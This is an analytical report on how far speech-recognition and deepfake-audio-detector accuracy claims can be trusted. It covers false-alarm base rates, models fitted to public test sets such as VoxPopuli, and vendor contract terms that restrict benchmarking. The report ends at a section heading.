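Vendors' accuracy claims cluster around 99%, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, and each vendor chooses its own recordings and threshold. Pindrop claims to detect 99% of fakes from voice generators it knows and over 90% from new ones, with false alarms on less than 1% of real speech. It bases these figures on a private collection of 20 million samples. In Podonos' test, Pindrop's detector missed 3.7% of the fakes, which is within the claimed range, but it flagged 6.2% of the real clips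 as fake.

NPR's test also suggests that Pindrop's false-alarm rate is higher than it claims. Pindrop advertises that it classified 81 of NPR's 84 clips correctly and caught every fake, so its three mistakes must have been false alarms. Only about half of the clips were real, which makes the false-alarm rate about 7%. With so few clips, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. If it were 1%, fewer than one in a hundred such tests would produce three or more false alarms in 42 real clips. Pindrop quotes the NPR result as 96.4% accuracy, right after claiming a false-alarm rate of less than 1%.

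Resemble AI warned its readers that one vendor's own figures can't be compared with another's, then announced that it had come first in Podonos' test in May. Its detector did come first, with 98.05% accuracy, but the same product was ninth by October. Its results on other tests matter more to a buyer than its rank. On DFBench, a separate leaderboard, it flagged 5.6% of real clips as fake, compared with 2.5% in Podonos' test. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 14 public test sets, and Resemble's equal error rate ranged from 0% to 33% across them. With all the sets pooled, its rate fell from 12.4% in that paper to 2.1% for a newer model in the mid-2026 standings reported in *Teffic-Audio* (2026). Because the sets are public, some of that improvement could come from training on similar material.

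Neural Defend has the most impressive result, with three errors in 4,524 clips in October. Podonos keeps the answers secret, but anyone can download the clips, and each vendor runs its own detector and sends in the predictions. The real half of the clips comes from three public collections of people reading aloud, including the audiobook collection LibriTTS. A vendor could identify those clips by matching them to the originals, and a detector might have been trained on the same recordings. Nothing suggests that Neural Defend matched the clips. But the result is weak evidence of how well its detector would work for a bank when an angry customer calls on a bad mobile connection, and as of October Podonos had not published any results for its telephone versions of the clips.

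### Fakes from circulation

Recordings that people have shared online are a harder test. The non-profit TrueMedia.org collected such recordings for *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) and ran eight commercial audio detectors on them, without giving the vendors the test data. The best detector was right 89% of the time and missed 16% of the fakes. Contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from naming it, so buyers couldn't use the result to choose a detector.

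The 89% may even be too high. When the researchers couldn't establish from other sources whether a recording was fake, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This favours commercial detectors, as they acknowledge. The open detectors that the researchers retrained on part of the collection were particularly weak on recordings with music, which a forger can add in seconds and which reduced their accuracy by 18%.

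These products date from December 2024, and newer tests of this kind have mostly left out commercial detectors. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures from seven platforms, in 14 languages. Nine of the eleven research detectors they tested had equal error rates below 8% on an old laboratory test. On the new recordings, all eleven had rates between 40% and 50%, little better than guessing. One detector's rate rose from 0.15% to 49.4%, and training it on more varied speech lowered that to 27.7%. In *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) got an average equal error rate of 3.5% across their test sets after adding recordings from four social media platforms to the training data. Detectors can evidently learn to handle circulated audio, but they need training examples that resemble it.

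Newer evidence on commercial products is limited. Dowerah and colleagues reported equal error rates of 1.3% to 4.0% for three commercial detectors on an English set of celebrity clips from social media. That set was already public, so vendors could have trained on it. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that synthetic audio fooled some detectors. All of them accepted a genuine clip of a reporter, but one clip is too few to estimate how often they mistake real speech for fake.

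### What "99% accurate" means on real calls

False alarms matter so much because nearly all callers are real. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls, of which 100 (one in a thousand) use a fake voice, and its detector is right about 99% of the fakes and 99% of the real voices. It catches 99 fakes. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 real callers, or 999 people. Of its 1,098 alarms, only 9% are correct. In general, if p is the share of fakes, d the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of real voices that it flags, the share of correct alarms is

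d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Half the clips in Podonos' test are fake, so the same detector's alarms would be correct 99% of the time in that test. The table shows the same calculation for the error rates that Podonos measured, again with one fake call in a thousand.

| Detector | Accuracy in the test (%) | Fakes caught, of 100 | Real callers flagged, of 99,900 | Correct alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
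| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 98.1 | 99 | 2,498 | 4 |
| Pindrop | 95.1 | 96 | 6,194 | 1.5 |
| Corsound AI | 87.8 | 77 | 999 | 7 |

Corsound's detector has the lowest accuracy of the four, but its alarms are correct more often than Pindrop's or Resemble's because it rarely flags real speech. The tradeoff is that it missed 23 fakes. It also gave no verdict on 14% of the clips. If one call in 10,000 were fake, only about 1% of the alarms from the "99% accurate" detector would be correct.

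These figures are rough. Podonos' clips last five seconds on average, and a whole call gives a detector more audio to work with, but phone lines make detection harder. A bank can also raise the threshold for an alarm. The 999 false alarms may be tolerable if each leads only to an extra security question, but not if each freezes a customer's account.

An employee can't reliably tell false alarms from correct ones by listening again. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about real and synthetic clips. They recognised 71% of the fakes, about the same share as participants in 2021, but judged only 64% of the real recordings to be real, down from 73%.

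## Models fitted to public tests

Developers can fit a model to a public test such as LibriSpeech or VoxPopuli in several ways, and the resulting gains don't carry over to customers' recordings.

### How a public test inflates a score

The most direct way to fit a model to a public test is to train it on the test recordings. Akeret (2026), in *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR*, identifies a likely case from 2024. The developer of a Swiss German recogniser publicly described the model as "trained and evaluated" on a list of datasets, including the All Swiss German Dialects Test Set. Akeret treats this as training on the test. The description doesn't make clear whether the developer used that set only for evaluation, so nobody can rely on the model's score on it.

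Training data can also resemble the test without containing it. Another Swiss German model had a word error rate of 12.1% on a test set called STT4SG-350. Of its 1,033 hours of training data, 502 came from the research group that made the test. The group's training data shares no sentences with the test but follows the same transcription conventions. Those conventions matter a lot for Swiss German, because it has no standard spelling and transcribers often turn it into standard German. (Akeret has a stake in this argument, because the paper's own recogniser has an error rate of 25.6%.) Hugging Face worries about developers who do this on purpose, by looking for training data that closely resembles one public dataset to improve their leaderboard average.

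Even without training on a test, a developer can use it to choose between versions of a model. The best score is then partly due to chance, as with Meta's 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. If chance moves each version's error rate by about 0.1 percentage points (one standard deviation), the best of 100 equally good versions will score about 0.25 points below its true error rate. That is enough to change the order on VoxPopuli, where 0.4 points separated the first and sixth of the models that Hume AI tested in 2026. Selection can also favour versions that happen to fit the test's quirks, and models built on the chosen version keep that fit.

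A model can also gain undeserved points by matching a test set's spelling habits. If the reference has "any one" and the software writes "anyone", the scoring program counts a substitution and a deletion. Developers used to write separate clean-up rules for each test set to avoid such errors. Leaderboards ended this by applying one normaliser to every test set, but Lebryk and colleagues point out that a large model can learn each dataset's conventions and switch between them itself.

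### Test sentences in language models' training data

Many newer recognisers combine a component that processes sound with a language model that predicts likely words. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, which can include the sentences in a speech test. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) found a substantial amount of the LibriSpeech and Common Voice test sets in public collections of this kind. This is hardly surprising for LibriSpeech, whose speakers read from old books that are freely available online.

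The researchers, most of them at Samsung, then compared language models trained with and without the test sentences. A model trained on the sentences was more likely to generate them, and a recogniser built on it gave them significantly higher probabilities. But the recognisers' error rates differed only slightly. In a clear recording the sound already determines most of the words, so earlier training on the sentence adds little.

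Leaked answers matter more in tests of written questions, where a model can reproduce the answer. *Gaperon* (2025) describes English and French language models whose developers deliberately added complete test sets late in training. This substantially affected the scores, but the developers thought such heavy leakage unlikely in practice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that some published language models could reproduce whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for those examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Heavy leakage evidently does happen, though these were tests of text, not speech.

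Speech researchers can seldom check for leakage directly. *PazaBench* (2026), a test of speech recognition in African languages, warns that providers do not always disclose their training data, and advises readers to use its results only to compare models. But even a comparison is unfair if one model has trained on the test and another has not. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) infers probable leakage from suspiciously good results, including near-perfect scores on a test in which models sort spoken requests by purpose. An easy test or a very capable model would also produce such scores.

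### Audio that contradicts the reference

In August 2026, Lebryk and five colleagues at Hume AI published a method for detecting models fitted to public tests that doesn't require access to the training data. They gave 11 open models audio from which the exact reference transcript could not be worked out. A recogniser that relies on the sound should seldom match the reference here, so frequent matches suggest that a model has learned something about the test.

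The researchers first looked for mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. They used a panel of four of the 11 models and flagged a probable mistake wherever all four differed from the reference in the same way. They found 1,113 of these in 745 clips, or 40% of the clips and roughly 3% of the words. Of the flagged mistakes, 93% also appear in Artificial Analysis's manual corrections. The researchers then counted how often each model wrote the mistake instead of what the speaker said.

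Six models repeated 18% to 30% of the mistakes: Cohere's Transcribe, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, IBM's Granite Speech, Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal and Boson AI's Higgs Audio. The other five repeated less than 10%. The same six had the lowest error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, while the rest had at least 6.5%.

Part of that relationship is automatic, because repeating the reference's mistakes lowers the measured error rate. If mistakes affect 3% of the words, a model that repeats 30% of them lowers its error rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and one that repeats 2% lowers it by less than 0.1. This could account for much of the gap between the two groups. A perfect recogniser would have an error rate of about 3% on the uncorrected test, so any model with a much lower rate must be repeating mistakes.

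Using the panel could have biased the results in favor of its own members, since all four belong to the group that seldom repeated the mistakes, so the researchers scored each member only on mistakes flagged by the other three. They also repeated the test using the corrections made by people, and the models divided into the same two groups. Six models repeated 38% to 52% of the mistakes people had corrected, and the other five repeated 7% to 19%. These rates are higher than in the first test, probably because people also corrected less obvious cases, on which the panel did not agree.

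*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a post by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird that Hume published with Hugging Face, illustrates the problem with a clip of a member of the European Parliament, who says "Thank you, Mr President" and then complains that a procedure is not secret. The 16-word reference transcript omits "Thank you", so a perfect transcript scores two errors, or 12.5%, while one that also omits those words scores zero. Six models leave out "Thank you" and the other five include it.

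The six models can transcribe the phrase. When the researchers cut clips of this kind down to the opening words, Parakeet wrote the thanks every time and Cohere's model did so 94% of the time, but neither ever did with the full clips. Phi-4 also left the thanks out of its English transcripts, but included them in 61% of its Spanish translations of the same audio.

### Silenced numbers and identical-sounding spellings

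The researchers also silenced numbers in recordings whose transcripts were correct, along with a little of the sound on either side and any repeats of the same number in the clip. A recogniser that can't detect the number should rarely write the right one. On LibriSpeech, some of the models with the best benchmark scores still wrote the silenced number in roughly 30% to 40% of examples.

On VoxPopuli, Cohere's model recovered 27% of the numbers. The researchers then kept only the numbers that were hardest to guess, based on the probability the models assigned them when the whole clip was silent. The rate for Cohere's model rose to 36%, and Canary-Qwen's rose from 14% to 24%. If the models had been guessing from the surrounding words, the rates should have fallen.

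In another clip, the speaker mentions "more than one thousand six hundred amendments" to the 2011 draft budget, but the reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Four models also wrote "1" or "one". The researchers had silenced the year in the audio, and one model still wrote it. A model might have guessed the year, but it is unlikely to produce "more than 1 amendments" from the context, because the phrase is both wrong and ungrammatical.

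For the spelling test, the researchers used pairs of spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli always has "Mr", while LibriSpeech has "Mister". Within LibriSpeech, some transcripts have "any one" and others "anyone". The researchers measured how often a model matched the reference for each spelling and called the lower of the two rates its switch rate. If a model matches "any one" 80% of the time and "anyone" 95%, its switch rate is 80%. A model that always uses one spelling scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most about 50%.

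Six of the 11 models matched the expected spelling of "Mr" or "Mister" significantly more than 50% of the time, and eight did so for "any one" or "anyone". Some matched it about 90% of the time. Switching between "Mr" and "Mister" probably doesn't improve a model's score on the Open ASR Leaderboard, because the leaderboard's normaliser is based on Whisper's, which turns "Mr" into "mister" before scoring, but it suggests that the model can tell the two datasets apart. Matching the expected spelling of "any one" can improve the score.

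### Changing the voice and the surrounding sound

The researchers next kept the words the same and changed the sound, using a speech synthesiser to clone the voices of speakers in the test set, people who spoke in the European Parliament in June 2026, and people with no connection to either. The June recordings are newer than any of the models' training data.

In the "Thank you" clip, five of the six models still left out the thanks when a clone of the original speaker read the sentence. Only Phi-4 left it out with the voice of one of the new parliamentary speakers, and none did with an unconnected synthetic voice. Clarity alone can't explain the difference. Synthetic speech is often clearer than a real recording, which might make the thanks easier to recognise, but the clone of the original speaker was synthetic too.

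For the silenced numbers, the researchers calculated how much the rest of the audio raised the probability of the right number. They called this the audio lift:

lift = (log P(number, given the clip) − log P(number, given silence)) / characters in the number

For Cohere's model, the average lift was 1.52 with the real recordings, 1.26 with clones of other speakers in the test set, 0.92 with clones of the new parliamentary speakers and 0.54 with an unconnected voice. Lift is measured in natural logarithms per character, so for a four-character number such as 2011, the real recording multiplies the probability by about 440 (e^(4 × 1.52)) and the unconnected voice by about 9. The sentences were identical, so the words around the gap can't explain the difference. With Whisper, the lift was higher for the unconnected voice (1.01) than for the real recordings (0.70), so synthetic speech doesn't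 generally make silenced numbers harder to recover.

The researchers also changed the audio around the reference mistakes, either by cutting clips down to the disputed words and their neighbours or by adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation at the end. The table shows the percentage of flagged mistakes that each model repeated. The last column comes from the real June 2026 recordings, which have different content and their own reference mistakes.

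| Model | Original clips | Cut short | Conversation added | New parliamentary recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 12 |
| NVIDIA Canary-Qwen | 23 | 12 | 5 | 15 |
| IBM Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 20 | 12 |
| Boson AI Higgs Audio | 21 | 12 | 3 | 17 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | 18 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
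| Moonshine Streaming | 6 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini | 4 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Moonshot Kimi-Audio | 3 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Adding conversation to the end of a clip reduced the repeated mistakes by two thirds or more in five of the six models, even though the words at the beginning stayed the same. When the researchers attached VoxPopuli speech to sentences in the cloned voices of new parliamentary speakers, the same five models repeated 4 to 10 percentage points more of the mistakes than with other speech attached. These models apparently respond to a sound typical of VoxPopuli recordings, perhaps from the microphones or the room.

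The researchers could largely switch off the behaviour in some of the models. They measured how VoxPopuli speech at the end of a clip changed a model's internal representation of the audio before it, and then removed that component. Cohere's model went from repeating 30% of the mistakes to 4%, Canary-Qwen from 23% to 2% and Parakeet from 18% to 1%. The modified models' error rates fell by 25% to 40% when scored against the corrected references, although they rose against the original ones. The method worked only partly on Granite and not at all on Phi-4, and it made Higgs Audio's transcripts worse in general.

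### Other explanations

Guessing from context can explain some of the results. A recogniser usually processes a whole clip before transcribing it, so it can use the words both before and after a gap. On a comparable set of VoxPopuli clips, Whisper, which hardly ever repeated the reference's mistakes, recovered 8% of the silenced numbers, probably close to what guessing can achieve. Cohere's model recovered 19% on that set and 7% on the new parliamentary recordings. Canary-Qwen and Granite recovered 5% on the old recordings and 6% on the new ones, which looks like guessing. When the researchers compared real VoxPopuli clips with the same sentences in new speakers' voices, the difference in recovered numbers was significant only for Cohere's model and Canary-Qwen.

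The high recovery rates on LibriSpeech may partly reflect text that the models' language components have already seen, as in Tseng and colleagues' work. Several models recovered fewer numbers from audiobooks recorded in 2026. Both sets of audiobooks come from LibriVox, a volunteer project that records out-of-copyright books, so the text of the newly recorded ones is probably online too. Remembered text is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, unless the books in the older set are better known.

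The spelling results are the easiest to explain by context. A model could predict the old-fashioned spelling "any one" from the old-fashioned language around it, and could likewise learn that people write "Mr" in parliamentary records and "Mister" in certain novels. Ayllon and colleagues, who ran an earlier version of the tests at Hume, called spelling switches a "broader but less severe" form of fitting.

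Context doesn't explain why a model would drop clearly audible words. All 11 models kept the thanks when an unconnected voice read the sentence. This counts against the argument a developer could make that the models have learned to tidy up speech, as the Parliament's transcribers do and many customers would like. A model that had learned to do so in general would drop the thanks in any voice.

On the original clips, the six models repeated 22% of the mistakes on average and the other five repeated 5%. On the new parliamentary recordings, the averages were 15% and 11%, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 4, as one would expect if the six had been fitted to the old recordings. However, Phi-4's rate did not fall, and Kimi-Audio's rose from 3% to 14%, although no developer could have fitted a model to recordings that did not yet exist. Some of the matches on the new recordings must have other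 causes, such as places where the panel was wrong and the reference was right.

The evidence that a model recognises the dataset by its sound is therefore strongest for Cohere's model and Canary-Qwen, and good for Parakeet and Higgs Audio. It is weaker for Phi-4, which did as badly on the new recordings, and for Granite, which repeated nearly as many mistakes after the researchers added conversation.

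### Intent, commercial services and Hume's interest

Nobody has shown that a developer did any of this deliberately. Lebryk and colleagues say they don't yet fully understand how the behaviour arises in training, but list leaked data, memorisation and the selection of versions by benchmark score as possible causes. In July, Ayllon and colleagues interpreted some of the results as "audio-level memorization". The August results make it less likely that the models memorised individual recordings, because clones of other speakers in the test set produced similar behaviour. In the Hugging Face version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training recordings, but the models didn't repeat mistakes more often for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%).

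A model could learn to omit the thanks without its developers intending it. VoxPopuli comes with official training recordings, which developers are free to use. If the transcripts of those recordings also leave out the thanks, a model trained on them will do the same. The amount of other training data may matter as well. Most of the affected models were trained on less than a million hours of audio, while Alibaba trained Qwen3-ASR on 40 million. Public datasets probably make up a larger share of a smaller collection and so influence the model more.

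The researchers tested only open models, so the study doesn't show that closed commercial services behave this way. Changing a model's internal representations requires access to the model, but the basic tests need only transcripts, so outsiders could run them on any service that transcribes their audio. The nearest thing to evidence about a closed service is that Google's Chirp 2 had a higher error rate on the corrected VoxPopuli references, which may have an innocent cause. Some open models are also commercial products. Cohere, for example, sells access to the successor to its model in the study.

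Hume sells voice products too, and it runs a benchmark with private recordings. Its post recommends private tests and names that benchmark as an example, so the company benefits if readers lose confidence in public tests. None of the 11 models is Hume's. The company has also published its scripts and the models' raw transcripts, so the developers can check the results. Hugging Face's involvement adds some credibility, since the findings cast doubt on scores on its own leaderboard, but its employee Bezzam co-wrote the post, not the paper.

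None of the five companies behind the six models appears to have replied publicly. In December, Cohere announced Transcribe 2, calling it the most accurate open-weight model on the Open ASR Leaderboard. The model lets customers choose between verbatim and clean transcripts. Its place on the leaderboard doesn't show whether it still repeats VoxPopuli's mistakes.

### The "Benchmark fitting" tab

The leaderboard added a tab called "Benchmark fitting" with the August post. It shows how often each model repeats the reference mistakes in VoxPopuli and how well it matches the spellings of the public datasets. According to Lebryk and colleagues' post, the tab covers all the models on the leaderboard. Srivastav and colleagues include closed services on the board as well as open models, so the tab could extend the tests to products that the study left out. It doesn't include the silenced numbers.

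A buyer can use the tab to interpret a narrow lead. If two models are half a point apart on VoxPopuli and the leader repeats 20 percentage points more of the transcripts' mistakes, repeating them improves its score by about 0.6 points (20% of 3%), so the other model is probably at least as accurate on what the speakers said. A low rate of repeated mistakes is less informative, because the corrected transcripts are also public, and a model trained on them would repeat few mistakes while still being fitted to the test.

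## Why vendors publish what they do, and what hinders outside testing

Ordinary commercial incentives are enough to explain most of the choices described so far. Few buyers can try thirty speech recognisers, so buyers tend to start with whatever figure ranks the products. In *Lies, damn lies, and benchmarks*, an article for Deepgram, Francisco and Fox (2024) observe that a benchmark score is easy to market because anyone can see which number is bigger. They add that the pressure to find such an advantage grows with the market.

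A launch adds to the pressure because a headline has room for only one claim, and the qualifications tend to get lost afterwards. For example, Deepgram's figure of 54.2% for Nova-3 came from comparing median error rates in its own streaming test. On Amazon's AWS marketplace, Deepgram credits Nova-3 with "a 54.2% lower word error rate than competitors". That line leaves out the median, the streaming mode and who ran the test.

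A buyer could run a test on its own recordings instead, but that costs money. The software is the cheap part. At Microsoft's price of $0.10 an hour, transcribing three hours of audio costs 30 cents. The reference transcript costs far more. If a careful transcriber needs five hours for each hour of speech, those three hours take 15 hours of work. Connecting to each service takes time too. An employee of Speechmatics who tested services from IBM, Microsoft and Google ran into an access token that expired after an hour, although the test set lasted four, and services that complained about files over 100 MB. One "internal server error" turned out, after several days of support tickets, to be about how a file was encoded. (The article ends by promoting Speechmatics as free of such problems.)

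The same employee mentions regularly testing Speechmatics against its competitors. Other vendors presumably do the same, and so hold many more results than they publish. A vendor loses nothing by leaving out a bad result, because nobody outside the company knows it exists. Speech vendors don't have to register their tests in advance, as drug companies generally must with clinical trials.

### What a buyer can infer from silence

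The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that companies can't hide bad results by staying silent. Suppose five vendors have error rates of 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12% on the same test. Each vendor knows its own rate and can't publish a false one, while buyers know only the range. If all five stay silent, buyers assume each has the average rate, 8%. The vendors with 4% and 6% therefore gain by publishing. The other three average 10%, so the vendor with 8% publishes as well. The remaining two average 11%, so the vendor with 10% also publishes. The last vendor gains nothing by staying silent, because buyers can work out that its rate is 12%.

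The argument depends on buyers knowing that the silent vendor has run the test. Suppose instead that each vendor has only a 50% chance of having run it. A silent vendor may now have a bad result or no result at all. The process stops earlier, with vendors publishing rates of 4%, 6% and 8% if they have them and keeping quiet about 10% and 12%. The average error rate of the silent vendors is then

(0.5 × (4 + 6 + 8) + 10 + 12) / (0.5 × 3 + 2) = 31 / 3.5 ≈ 8.9%

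If a vendor measures a 12% error rate and doesn't publish it, even buyers who allow for the possibility that it is hiding something will estimate the rate at 8.9%.

Speech vendors can choose among dozens of tests, and even an average product will probably win one of them. A missing result is informative only if buyers expect every serious vendor to have run the test. FLEURS may be such a test for multilingual recognisers, since the recordings are free and running them costs little. But if a vendor publishes no result for noisy phone calls from Glasgow, a buyer can't tell whether the product did badly or was never tested on them.

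Outside tests would solve the problem, because the vendor would no longer decide whether the result appears.

### Vendors that warn against benchmarks

Some vendors tell buyers to distrust the kind of figures they publish themselves. Francisco and Fox describe three ways to mislead with a benchmark. A vendor can test on unrealistically clean audio, such as a professional actor reading in a soundproof room. It can report only an average, after dropping files its model handles badly or adding files its competitors find hard. It can also train its model on the test data. Francisco and Fox advise buyers to assume that vendors may have trained on any public test set. They also recommend box plots, which show how error rates vary across files.

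Eight months later, Francisco followed only part of this advice in the Nova-3 launch post. The test included realistic audio such as phone calls. But Francisco and Fox had said that buyers need to know which kinds of audio a model handles best, and the post gave only overall medians. A box plot wouldn't prevent cherrypicking either, because a vendor can make the whole plot look better by leaving out the files its model handles worst.

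AssemblyAI warns in its documentation that public benchmarks "can be misleading due to overfitting and benchmark gaming" and strongly recommends that customers test on their own audio. The warning appears directly above the company's own error rates. AssemblyAI also offers a benchmarking tool to customers who contact it. For third-party results, it recommends the Hugging Face leaderboard but notes that customers would have to host many of the models listed there themselves.

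The charitable reading is that the advice to test on one's own audio is right. Rankings change with the audio, and a vendor can't have trained on calls that a buyer has never released. People who run benchmarks professionally also know better than most how easily the results mislead.

However, the advice is also good for business. It lets a company advertise a number and disclaim it on the same page, and gives the company a ready answer to any outside test it loses. A buyer who follows the advice opens an account, connects the service to its own software and perhaps talks to the sales staff, and by then is close to becoming a customer. AssemblyAI's tool also gives the company a part in a test that the buyer may consider its own.

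Buyers who test on their own audio should check what the vendor may do with it. Deepgram's *Terms of Service* (2026) allow the company to use customers' recordings to train and test its models indefinitely, unless the customer opts out in each request. AssemblyAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) also permit training, with an opt-out that may depend on the customer's pricing plan. Soniox says in its *Terms of service* (2026) that it doesn't train or evaluate its models on customers' content. If a buyer tests several vendors on the same calls every year, one of them could have trained on those calls by the second year.

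### Apple's silence

A company can also publish no accuracy figures. According to Inscribe's *Apple's New Speech API vs Whisper* (2026), Apple released none for SpeechAnalyzer or for the older recogniser it replaces. SpeechAnalyzer runs on the user's device, and app developers can use it on iOS 26 and macOS 26. Inscribe, which makes a transcription app, tested both recognisers and three of OpenAI's smaller Whisper models in July on 5,559 LibriSpeech recordings. The table gives their word error rates in per cent.

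| Recogniser | Clear recordings | Harder recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Apple SpeechAnalyzer | 2.12 | 4.56 |
| Whisper Small | 3.74 | 7.95 |
| Whisper Base | 5.42 | 12.51 |
| Whisper Tiny | 7.88 | 17.04 |
| Apple's older recogniser | 9.02 | 16.25 |

Inscribe sells on-device transcription software, so it benefits if people believe such software is accurate. It has little reason to favour one of the five recognisers over another, because its app includes them all. It tested no cloud service and no Whisper model larger than Small, and its article also advertises the app.

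Inscribe acknowledges that readers should be suspicious and gives them ways to check its work. It released every transcript from the two Apple recognisers, so anyone can rescore them. It also compared its six Whisper scores with OpenAI's published ones and found that all of its own were 0.1 to 0.4 points higher, which makes a serious scoring mistake unlikely. Inscribe says the Apple figures "inherit the validation" from this comparison. That is true of the scoring, but the comparison can't rule out that Apple trained on LibriSpeech.

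Apple published no scores for SpeechAnalyzer, although the recogniser performed well, at least on audiobooks. On the clear recordings, SpeechAnalyzer running on a laptop came within about 0.6 points of the scores that AssemblyAI measured for its own model and OpenAI's, although the two companies scored their tests separately. Apple probably had little to gain from publishing, because it supplies the recogniser with the operating system and doesn't have to persuade anyone to shortlist it. It also published no scores for a poor recogniser, so developers could not judge the quality of either from Apple's silence.

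### Contracts that restrict testing

Outside testers need access to a product, and vendors can attach conditions to that access. The practice began with databases. In 1982, David DeWitt, then an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, tested several databases with two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, telephoned the chair of the department. By an account quoted in the blog post *"The DeWitt Clause" – Oracle, really?*, Ellison demanded that the university fire DeWitt, and the department refused. (The blogger asks whether part of the story is true.)

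Oracle then forbade its customers to publish benchmarks. According to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), this "DeWitt clause" became standard among database vendors and is a primary reason published comparisons often don't name the products. Databricks sells a competing product and wrote the article to announce that it was dropping the clause. Microsoft adopted one too. *The DeWitt Clause: Why You Rarely See Database Benchmarks* quotes the licence for Microsoft's SQL Server database, which requires customers to get written approval before disclosing any benchmark result to a third party.

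Several speech vendors now have similar terms. Deepgram's terms, updated on 6 August 2026, forbid use "for competitive purposes, including model training, benchmarking and other competitive analysis". An enterprise contract from March 2024 already ruled out competitive use without Deepgram's written consent (Deepgram, 2024).

Under AssemblyAI's terms of 1 July 2026, customers may not "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking". If "competitive" applies only to "analysis", the ban covers all benchmarking, including the tests that AssemblyAI recommends in its documentation. The company probably means the word to apply to both nouns, which would aim the ban at rivals, because the same section sets conditions for recordings that customers send in for testing. But neither AssemblyAI nor Deepgram makes clear whether a comparison published by a university counts as "competitive".

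Soniox's terms of 29 June 2026 allow customers to test the product and compare it with others for internal purposes. Customers may not publish the results in a "false, misleading, deceptive, or commercially disparaging manner", and Soniox could argue that an accurate but unfavourable result is "commercially disparaging". Soniox also forbids customers to use their tests to develop any dataset or benchmark, even for research, so an academic who released a public test together with Soniox's transcripts might break the terms. Speechmatics' undated *Terms of Service* don't mention benchmarks, but they prohibit using the software to improve a competing product, which might apply to a rival that runs tests to find its own weaknesses.

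Google and Amazon let customers publish benchmarks on certain conditions. Under Google Cloud's *Service Terms*, customers who publish must run the test themselves, include everything needed to repeat it, and let Google test the customers' own products and publish the results. Nobody may test on behalf of another very large cloud provider without Google's consent. A thread on a Google forum, *DeWitt Clause*, quotes a stricter version for Google's Spanner database, which required Google's written consent to publish.

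AWS's *Service Terms* (2026), updated on 11 May, impose similar duties, and AWS claims the right to test a customer's products "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in that customer's terms. If Deepgram tested Amazon's recogniser, AWS could apparently publish a test of Deepgram's despite Deepgram's ban. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) compares this effect to copyleft, which requires anyone who passes on modified versions of certain free software to give others the same freedom. The blogger, who isn't a lawyer, wonders whether the clause would work this way. AWS also treats customers' observations about its beta products as confidential, so testers can't warn others about faults before general release.

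A duty to disclose the method is much better for buyers than a ban, but it could obstruct some of the best tests. A hospital can't release recordings of its patients, and a leaderboard that publishes its held-out recordings can no longer use them as a held-out test. AWS doesn't define "all information necessary to replicate" a test. If that information includes the audio, neither could publish results for Amazon's recogniser, though a detailed description might be enough.

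### Whether vendors enforce these terms

There seems to be no public case of a speech vendor suing over a published benchmark. Vendors routinely publish comparisons with each other. For example, AssemblyAI's benchmark page includes Deepgram's Nova-3, though AssemblyAI may have obtained permission, or Deepgram may not have thought it worth objecting. Academics publish unflattering results too. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) names both companies and reports that all eight services tested got more than half the words wrong for speakers with the most severe speech disorders.

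People asked the same question about Oracle's clause long ago. On a mailing list for PostgreSQL, a free database, one participant asked whether Oracle had ever punished anyone for publishing a benchmark. Lane replied in *Re: Benchmark* that Oracle would hold back only if the publisher hadn't annoyed it enough, but gave no example.

Courts may not uphold every such clause. In 2003, in a case brought by state attorney general Eliot Spitzer, a New York court stopped the security software company Network Associates from telling customers that they couldn't publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. The court found the wording deceptive, so the ruling leaves open whether a plainly worded clause between two businesses would be enforceable.

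Even without going to court, a vendor can make testing difficult because it controls access to the service. Deepgram may suspend a customer for any reason, with or without notice, and Soniox lists "misleading benchmarking" among its grounds for suspension. A leaderboard that runs new tests every week would be especially vulnerable to suspension.

A contract kept the researchers in TrueMedia.org's study of fake-voice detectors from naming the best product. This is the clearest known effect of a contract on a published voice test. Contract terms may also have discouraged researchers from starting or publishing tests, but such cases leave no public record.

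### The Nemesysco case

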